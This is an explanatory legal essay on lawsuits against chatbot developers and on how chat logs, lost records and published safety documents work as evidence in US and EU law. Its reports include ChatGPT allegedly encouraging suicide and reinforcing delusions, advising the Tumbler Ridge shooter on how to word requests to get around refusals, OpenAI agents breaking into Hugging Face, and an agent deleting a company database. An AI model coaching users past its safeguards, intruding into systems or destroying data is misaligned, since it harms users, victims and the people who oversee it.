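By early December 2026, only one of the lawsuits against chatbot developers discussed here had ended in a judgment. OpenAI won it, partly because of what the chat log showed. In most of the others, the two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same conversations. The company cites refusals and advice to seek help, while claimants cite harmful replies and signs that the company knew, or could have known, that someone was in danger. Courts have not yet tested most of these claims.

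### A false story that its reader did not believe

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered gun rights, used the chatbot to summarise a real lawsuit. It correctly summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the full complaint, it replied that it could not open links but then produced a summary anyway. In that summary, Walters, who had no part in the real case, had stolen money from a gun-rights group.

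Most of the log helped OpenAI. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link and that its training data ended before the date of the lawsuit. Riehl testified that he had seen it make things up before, and that he found out within about an hour and a half that the story was false. He never published it. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia state court granted OpenAI summary judgment, partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact.

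OpenAI might have won even with a less helpful log, because the ruling also rested on two grounds that had little to do with the chat. First, Judge Cason found no evidence of fault. Walters had not shown what a more careful company would have done, and OpenAI had warned users about errors and presented expert testimony on its efforts to reduce them. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product known to make mistakes, but Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability. Second, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

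Riehl was a sceptical professional who could explain in court what he had believed. In lawsuits over a user's death, the user cannot give that evidence. Many claimants in these cases also rely on strict liability, under which warnings and careful work are a less complete defence.

### Two readings of Adam Raine's chats

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents found the chats on his phone, so they could read them without OpenAI's cooperation. They sued OpenAI in August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

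The family argues that ChatGPT encouraged Adam and that OpenAI's own software detected the danger. According to their complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's automatic moderation flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company never ended a conversation as a result. The parents point out that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material, which suggests it could have done the same for self-harm.

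OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a "full reading" of the chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused the death. The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The chatbot had also refused to answer many of his questions about self-harm, according to the court filing quoted in AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*. OpenAI added that Adam had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

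Both sides' counts could be accurate. A message that mentions suicide may offer a helpline number or something harmful, so the 1,275 mentions do not show how often the chatbot encouraged it. Nor do 100 good replies make up for a dangerous one. What Adam wrote about his past helps both sides, because it supports OpenAI's argument that his illness had other causes and shows that he had told the chatbot how vulnerable he was.

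The timing of a chatbot's warnings can matter more than their number. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes claims by the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, that ChatGPT harmed him after its upgrade to the GPT-4o model. CNN reviewed his last conversation with ChatGPT and reported that it first gave him a crisis-line number after about four and a half hours. In a count of warnings, that message would appear as a working safeguard, but a jury might think it came far too late.

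The Raine case has made little progress towards a trial. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until they had a trial judge (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among them. In the latest reported step, on 4 August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lawyers to lead the claimants' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). In October four more people's cases reached the San Francisco court, and the organisation behind them expected them to join the group.

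### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Staff reviewed and closed the account but did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

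By September, victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The government of British Columbia then filed its own. The main allegation is that OpenAI was negligent because its leaders rejected its investigators' recommendation to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province argues in its filing, quoted in Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

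OpenAI disputes some claimants' account of how it made that decision. They say Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, was responsible for it and that OpenAI put its reputation first. Claims Journal reported that Jason Kwon, another executive, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. In a letter to Canadian officials in February, OpenAI said its reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that it then required before contacting police. It has since made that threshold more flexible. Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police.

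The chats can show what the reviewers could see, but not what they recommended or who overruled them. The court will need emails, meeting notes and the account's case file for that. If the investigators recommended a referral, their memo could hurt OpenAI more than anything the chatbot wrote, because it would show that the company's own experts thought the danger serious enough to report.

### The fight over the shooter's chats

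British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that the province had asked OpenAI for the chat history and that the company had refused. Mother Jones magazine published parts of it that autumn, citing unnamed sources, and reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to get around its own safeguards.

Once the chats were part of the court record, OpenAI asked to keep them sealed. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in Northern California rejected the request. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found that the company had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's usual right to see court records. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already revealed much of the material.

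OpenAI had relied on Canadian privacy law, the ongoing police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits when companies may disclose users' messages. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. She called the reference to privacy law "vague" and held that OpenAI had not shown the Act applied to ChatGPT.

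The order allowed the narrow redactions the claimants had requested for guidance on weapons and explosives. Corley refused their request to remove possible sexual content involving a minor, because one of the main issues was how ChatGPT had responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems. Everything else was due for release on 8 December.

Redaction can hide dangerous instructions, which could help another attacker, and leave the rest public. The privacy concern is harder to answer. People tell chatbots things they would not want published after their deaths, and other users may worry about a precedent. But in this case, the request had been pending for more than a month and nobody had come forward to argue for the shooter's privacy.

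OpenAI also wants to move the lawsuits to Canada. In September it argued that British Columbia's courts were best placed to judge local policing, mental-health care and schools, and that most witnesses and records were there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Sharma replied that the decision not to call the police was made in the United States. The location could change what the plaintiffs have to prove with the log, because product claims in British Columbia generally require negligence, while California also allows strict liability.

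### How refusals became a defence

OpenAI used the log in its own defence in another motion to dismiss, which EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) dates to 6 December. The company said the model had declined more than 1,800 prompts and urged professional help in over 500 messages, and that more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any claimant. The judge will hear the motion on 11 February 2027.

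The claimants describe a very different conversation. In one amended complaint, filed on 8 December, the husband of the murdered educational assistant alleges that ChatGPT wrote violent stories, discussed mass-casualty planning and suggested how to word requests to avoid refusals. He also alleges that the last message arrived on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing".

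These descriptions are compatible, because a model can refuse a request, suggest a counsellor and then answer a reworded version. The refusals show that safeguards were operating, but also that the software repeatedly classified this user's requests as unacceptable. A long list of them therefore makes it harder for a company to argue that the danger was not clear. But a model may refuse requests for graphic fiction as well as requests for practical help with an attack, and only the latter are good evidence of a coming crime.

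The lack of a reference to the school helps OpenAI argue that it could not have identified the victims. It helps less against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, who could have approached the user without knowing her target.

The counts may not matter much in February. When a defendant asks a US judge to dismiss a case this early, the judge normally assumes that the facts the claimant alleges are true. A judge can sometimes consider a whole document if the complaint relies on it, much as the Supreme Court relied on the chase video in Scott v. Harris. But 10,000 messages are much harder to take in than a six-minute video, and which messages matter is part of the dispute.

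### Stored, flagged or read

A company can hold evidence of danger that no employee is aware of. The table separates three situations that lawyers may all call "knowledge."

| What happened to the messages | What that can show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A server stored them | The company could have found out | The Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about |
| Software flagged them | The company had an automatic warning | The 377 flags alleged in the Raine case |
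| An employee read them | The company knew what the user had written | The Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account |

ChatGPT normally generates conversation titles automatically, although users can change them. If ChatGPT generated the title quoted in the amended complaint, it summarised the topic correctly, but that doesn't mean anyone at OpenAI had seen it. Courts will have to decide whether a summary produced by a company's software counts as the company's knowledge, or only as a reason the company should have looked at the conversation.

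A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University shows how much difference human review makes. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has told a federal court that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI can say the same about the second account. Its staff reviewed the first, so there it has to argue that what they read was not alarming enough.

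If reading a flagged account creates evidence of what the company knew, a developer might feel safer reading fewer of them. That would be risky, because the chats would still be on its servers and a jury might consider it negligent to ignore them. Reading fewer accounts would also have left the first Tumbler Ridge account open. But a company that reviews accounts and keeps poor notes of its reasons is in the worst position, because it can prove that it looked but not why it decided to do nothing.

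Some defences do not depend on the log. In the Florida case, the widow has had to argue that constitutional free speech protections don't cover OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If a court disagreed, OpenAI could win even with a damaging transcript.

### Who can obtain another person's chats?

The Raines had their son's phone, but people harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot usually have to ask the company for the chat logs. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. AP reported that OpenAI had declined to give the estate the full chat history. The estate had to rely on the parts Soelberg had posted online.

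Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had urged the court in the Raine case to read a boy's entire chat history. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because Raine's parents were suing over their own son's conversations, while Adams's estate wanted those of the man who had killed her. But a developer can benefit from a partial record if it produces full histories when they help its case and cites privacy when they might not. A firm rule on access after a user's death would be fairer than settling the question case by case.

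Soelberg's own estate has also sued, so the chats now matter to both the victim's side and the killer's. OpenAI asked a federal court to pause or dismiss that case because similar claims were already before a state court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused and criticised the company for "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law", Courthouse News reported. The ruling concerned only which court should hear the dispute, so it did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or what the chats proved.

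A California judge ordered disclosure much faster in a case where someone was in immediate danger. A woman sued in April 2026, saying that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to plan threats against her and would do so again. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge kept the account blocked and gave OpenAI until 17 April to provide his chats to her lawyers. The user was alive and had his own interest in privacy, but the chats went to her lawyers, not the public.

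### Twenty million conversations in the New York Times case

The New York Times and other publishers say that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them. They sought users' chats to measure how often this happens. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its duty to keep new consumer chats ended that September.

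In July, Wang refused to seal even filings about the preservation dispute, though OpenAI said they contained sensitive technical information, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Can’t Shield ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025).

The parties next disputed a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI had offered a sample of that size when the publishers asked for more, but later proposed to search it and hand over only the relevant chats. It told the court that more than 99.99% of the sampled chats had nothing to do with the case. That would still leave up to 2,000 relevant ones, which could be plenty of evidence. The publishers may also need the irrelevant chats, because calculating how common copying is requires knowing the total.

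Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with users' identities removed, and declined to reconsider in December (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI also objected to a second order, which gave the same logs to claimants in a related class action. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld disclosure. He rejected OpenAI's comparison of its users to people whose phone calls investigators had secretly recorded, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company (National Law Review).

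In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. The timing matters to the publishers' claim because later logs would show how well the filter worked but provide little evidence of what the model had done before. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) also reported that Wang had put off deciding whether to penalise OpenAI.

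None of these orders decided whether OpenAI had infringed copyright. The company has lost control over a large part of its logs, but they could still help it if copying turns out to be very rare.

### States compare the chats with the company's promises

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the new complaints share long identical passages. The states mainly claim that OpenAI told parents and other users that its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include chats that allegedly encouraged violence, suicide or delusions, or gave dangerous medical advice. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper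 consent.

For this kind of claim, a harmful chat matters mainly because it contradicts a public statement. A few examples cannot prove a general promise of safety false, since a product used by more than a billion people will sometimes fail. OpenAI could respond with figures on how often its safeguards work, but the states could then ask for the logs behind those figures, as the publishers did in New York.

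The states also quote OpenAI's admissions about its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents. California sued over the break-in on 16 November, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

In the Hugging Face cases there may be little argument over which company's agents did it, because OpenAI and outside investigators have already published accounts based on the transcripts. The transcripts could still help OpenAI argue that it could not have foreseen what happened, for instance if they show agents finding a route that no earlier test had revealed. They would help California if they show agents probing the same weakness for weeks.

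### How the cases have ended

The table covers the disputes described above and one group that ended in settlement. Each lawsuit by a claimant or government counts as one claim, so a single event can produce many.

| Result by early December 2026 | Dispute | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment for the developer | Walters | 1 |
| Judgment against the developer | None | 0 |
| Settlement | Character.AI and Google | Several |
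| No reported judgment | Coordinated California cases, including Raine and Shamblin | 12 |
| No reported judgment | Four private suits filed in October | 4 |
| No reported judgment | Tumbler Ridge, including British Columbia's suit | 38 |
| No reported judgment | State governments | 10 |
| No reported judgment | Florida State University, Soelberg's estate, the stalking case and the New York Times | 4 |

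At least 68 claims therefore had no reported judgment yet, compared with one that did. More than half of the 68 concern a single shooting, so they are not all separate tests of whether logs help developers. Most of the claims are also less than a year old, and the easiest cases to decide tend to finish first. Walters had an unusually weak case because he had no financial loss and the only known reader of the story had not believed it.

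It is even harder to tell from the settlements whether logs helped or hurt. In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot Character.AI, agreed to settle lawsuits over harm to underage users, including two suicides, according to court documents described in Law360's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida had allowed most of one of these cases to go ahead. The companies may have feared how a jury would react to the chats, or simply wanted to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

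In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Moffatt kept a screenshot, and this record settled the case because his complaint was about a single wrong answer. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Benavides v. Tesla, the Autopilot case, also reached a verdict, but it concerned a car's recorded data rather than a chatbot's.

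### Why the number of refusals does not settle whether a product is defective

A count of refusals leaves out how many dangerous requests the model answered. Even if every refused request was dangerous, the 1,800 refusals OpenAI cited in the Tumbler Ridge motion could be a large or small share of all the dangerous requests the model received.

| Share of dangerous requests refused | Refused | Answered |
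|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,800 | 18 |
| 90% | 1,800 | 200 |
| 50% | 1,800 | 1,800 |

A high refusal rate may not be enough against a determined user either. If a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and each rewording has an independent 10% chance of success, someone who tries ten versions has about a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and a user who learns from each refusal may succeed sooner. Many refusals could therefore mean that the safeguards held, or that the user kept trying until a request got through.

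The legal question also concerns the design as a whole. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the coordinated cases as an attempt to apply traditional product liability to a new technology, in which claimants call ChatGPT "unreasonably dangerous". Under California law, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. If the evidence cannot settle that comparison, the outcome favours the claimant by default.

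Refusals are relevant to both tests because they show that the product had safeguards and how it behaved with one user. But they don't rule out defects in other parts of the design. Claimants in the ChatGPT cases object to features such as flattery and the reinforcement of delusions, and a model can do both while refusing every request for instructions. The courts must also decide whether a chatbot's conversation counts as a product.

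Better evidence would compare designs. Experts could give the same conversations to a version with stricter safeguards, or to a rival's model, and see which replies changed. Large samples like those in the New York Times case could show how often the model answers dangerous requests and refuses harmless ones across all its users. The Raine family's point about copyrighted material is already an argument of this kind, since a system that can block a request for a book can presumably block a conversation about self-harm. It is less certain that blocking the conversation would have been safer, because cutting off someone in crisis might push them towards help or leave them with nobody to talk to.

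## What does the law do with records that are kept, lost or published?

Records can help a developer defeat a negligence claim by showing that it worked carefully, but they can also prove that it knew of a danger and did nothing. A US federal judge can usually tell a jury to assume that lost data would have hurt the company's case only if the company meant to keep the data from the other side. Under EU rules that start on 9 December 2026, a court presumes that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, whatever its reason.

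### When proof of care becomes proof of knowledge

American judges often explain negligence with a formula from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less (*B*) than the probability of harm (*P*) times the size of the loss (*L*):

B < P × L

In an invented example, a developer sells an AI system that advises doctors on drug doses, and its staff find a flaw. In an internal report, they estimate a 10% chance that the flaw will cause $50 million of harm in the next year, an expected harm of $5 million. The developer does not fix the flaw, and a patient is injured.

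| Cost of repairing the flaw | Negligence | Strict liability for a defect |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Liable | Liable |
| $8 million | Not liable | Liable |

If the repair would have cost $2 million, the report is strong evidence for the patient, because the developer's own figures show that the repair was worth making. If it would have cost $8 million, the report gives the developer a good defence to negligence but does not help it under strict liability.

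In real cases, juries rarely do this calculation, and few companies can estimate such a probability with confidence. American courts also often weigh risks against benefits when they decide whether a design is defective, so the developer's figures could matter under strict liability too. But the court is then judging the product rather than the effort behind it, so test results count for more than proof that staff held safety meetings.

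### When a record goes missing

Courts have long let juries infer that evidence a party will not produce would have hurt that party's case, which lawyers now call an adverse inference. In Armory v Delamirie (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce the missing stone in court, so the judge told the jury to value it as a stone of the finest quality.

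In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic data that a party should have kept for a lawsuit but lost through a lack of reasonable care, and that nobody can restore or replace. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to make up for it, such as letting lawyers tell the jury what happened. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the data before ending the case or ordering an adverse inference, which presumes that the lost data was unfavorable to that party.

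Until the rule took its current form in 2015, some federal courts allowed adverse inferences against parties that had lost records through carelessness. The committee that drafted the change reasoned that a file lost by accident might have helped either side. It also worried that companies were storing enormous amounts of data because they feared penalties for losing it.

After the game developer Epic sued Google over its app store, Google continued to let employees decide whether to save many of their internal chats, and unsaved chats disappeared after 24 hours. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep evidence from its opponents, and he let the jury infer that the missing chats would have hurt the company. Epic won, although nobody can tell how much the missing chats contributed to the verdict.

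In the example in the section on cars, hiding a bad record was cheaper than settling for $60 million if the chance of being found out and paying $243 million was below about 25%. An adverse inference lowers that threshold. If the claimant can show that a record is missing, and the resulting suspicion costs the company $30 million on average when the contents never emerge, the threshold falls to about 14%. If the suspicion costs $60 million or more, hiding the record never saves money.

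Rule 37(e) does little about data that a company deletes early. The duty to keep data normally begins only when a party can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, so a developer that routinely deletes chats after 30 days may have broken no rule if a victim comes forward in the third month. The rule would also have done little for the plaintiffs in the Florida Autopilot case, because their experts had recovered the data and the judge found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld it on purpose.

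### The EU's presumption of a defect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it counts software as a product. Under Article 9, an injured person must first present enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible. The court then requires the company to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can make the company present the evidence in an understandable form, which may matter if the evidence is a log with thousands of entries.

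Under Article 10, the claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company can still try to prove that the product was safe. Chambers' *Defective by Design* calls the presumption "a powerful incentive to cooperate".

| | US Rule 37(e) | EU Articles 9 and 10 |
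|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | Electronic data lost after the duty to keep it began | Relevant evidence the company has |
| Intent needed | Yes, for an adverse inference | No |
| Most common serious consequence | The jury may assume the lost data was unfavourable | The court presumes a defect |
| Main gap | Data deleted before anyone could foresee a lawsuit | Evidence the company never had or no longer has |

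A developer can face a presumption even if it discloses everything. If technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. A complete log that nobody can interpret may therefore count against the developer, whereas in an ordinary lawsuit it would count against the claimant. Courts also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use or breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

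Under the directive, a good log protects a company less if it shows that someone other than the victim was at fault. Article 13 lets a court reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but not if a third party was. In the Florida case, Tesla owed only a third of the compensation because jurors mostly blamed the driver. Under Article 13, it would have owed the victims, who were bystanders, the full amount, though it could have tried to recover some of it from the driver.

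The directive compensates people, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data they do not use for work. PocketOS, whose business database an AI agent deleted, could not have claimed under it.

### Which countries are ready

The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. AI models already on sale by then remain under the older rules, and courts may have to decide how big an update must be to count as a new product.

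Each member state must also write the rules into its own law, and many are late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith published less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October, so at least four countries have now acted. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

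In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company, though judges must interpret existing national law in line with it where they can. Countries that meet the deadline may still differ on disclosure. The law firm Covington (2025), in a survey it updated in August 2026, notes that Denmark's draft would let courts order a company to compile new documents from information it already has. Finland's draft limits orders to existing evidence and rules out fines for disobeying them, so the main sanction there would be the presumption of a defect.

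The directive does not help people who sue for negligence. A separate proposed AI Liability Directive would have given them similar rights to evidence and a presumption about causation, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagree about it.

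### Logging duties that start later

The EU's AI Act will partly address the problem of records that nobody made. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a school place. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition. These must include the time of each use and the people who verified a match.

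Two other articles require companies to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 19 covers providers, the Act's term for companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 26 covers deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

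These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them in a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Type of high-risk system | New start date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) adds that a company can keep selling units of an existing model under this exemption as long as the design stays the same.

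Stricter liability will therefore begin almost a year before the first logging duties. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, but the minimum period for keeping logs is so short that a developer could lawfully delete them long before that deadline. Ordinary chatbots are usually not high-risk systems, so these duties would not have covered most of the conversations at issue in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

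Once the duties apply, breaking them could also affect liability. Under one of the directive's recitals, which guide judges in interpreting it, courts should presume a product defective if, for example, it lacks legally required logging. The case is harder if the product can keep logs but the company that owns it deletes them too soon, because the fault then lies in the company's conduct rather than in the product.

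### What published safety documents can prove

Developers also publish records voluntarily. A system card describes a model's abilities, test results and known risks. A risk report describes the dangers a company thinks its models pose. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o shows how such a document can help either side. Testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, and OpenAI warned in the card that people might form social relationships with it and rely on it emotionally. OpenAI said it intended to study this further. The passage is evidence that the company looked for subtle harms and told the public about them. But someone who claims to have become dependent on GPT-4o can cite the same passage as proof that OpenAI knew of the risk before the harm occurred.

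US rules of evidence make it easier to use these documents against a developer than for it. The hearsay rule generally bars using statements made outside court to prove that their contents are true. It has an exception for an opponent's own statements, so a claimant can quote a damaging passage from a developer's system card. To prove its tests were thorough, a developer will usually need a witness who can answer questions about them, or another exception to the rule. In the Walters defamation case, OpenAI used expert testimony to describe its efforts to reduce errors.

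One company's documents can also raise the standard its rivals must meet. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), Learned Hand found tugboat owners at fault because their boats had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most tugs had none. If a developer publishes an effective and affordable safeguard, claimants can ask why other developers did not use it.

Documents from outside evaluators are more persuasive because the evaluators might have reached a different conclusion. NHTSA's findings helped Toyota for the same reason. In November 2026, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review, METR criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating this acceleration.

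Anthropic could not later deny having heard METR's objection, although the criticism does not show that Anthropic harmed anyone or meant to mislead. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason not to publish it, but a future claimant now knows that it exists and can ask a court for it.

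A company faces greater legal risk when it repeats its safety claims to investors. Under US securities law, it can be liable to them for an important false statement in a filing for a share sale, even if it did not intend to deceive them. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing of this kind that it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

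How much an outside report can prove depends on who controls its publication. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

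These terms are much better than letting a company summarise its own tests. A court should still ask what a redaction covers before treating a favourable report as proof of care. Publishing the number of redactions and the reason for each would help, since a report missing one page about chip designs is more reassuring than one missing its main evidence.

### Trading transparency for immunity

A safe harbour, which protects parties from liability if they meet stated conditions, could make publication much less risky for developers. The clearest American proposal is the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil lawsuits over errors their AI makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client.

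To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and the specification for how the model should behave. It would also have to tell professionals about the system's known limits and failures. It could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to give a written reason for doing so. It would have to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding an important new kind of failure. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct. The bill has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

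The bargain has advantages. Every user would benefit from a published list of failures, whereas a lawsuit helps mainly the person who brings it. Doctors and lawyers already have a duty to check the tools they rely on, and more information would help them do it. Developers would have less reason to fear that an honest document would be used as evidence against them.

The main weakness is that a developer could earn immunity by describing a problem without fixing it. In the dosing example, it would normally pay $2 million for the repair to avoid $5 million in expected liability. With immunity, it could publish a warning instead, unless a court considered that reckless. Patients, doctors and their insurers would then bear the $5 million. They would gain by jointly paying for the repair, but thousands of separate buyers may struggle to organise this. A large hospital chain could refuse to buy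 the system until the developer repaired it.

Immunity might also reward mere paperwork, as Krawiec warned about compliance programmes, unless someone checked that the disclosures were true and complete. Aviation is not a close precedent for such a broad exchange of immunity for disclosure, because its limits on the use of records do not stop a victim's family from suing the airline.

State laws have offered much weaker protection. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a few practices, such as developing AI with the intent to encourage self-harm. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation. A company also has a defence if it discovers the violation through its own testing, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised risk framework, such as the one published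 by the US standards agency NIST. This defence gives companies a reason to look for problems, but it doesn't protect them from lawsuits that injured people bring under other laws.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI. Those that met its documentation requirements would have been presumed to have taken such care. In May 2026, before the law took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower one on automated decisions, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the presumption, and relies mainly on documentation and on notices to the people affected.

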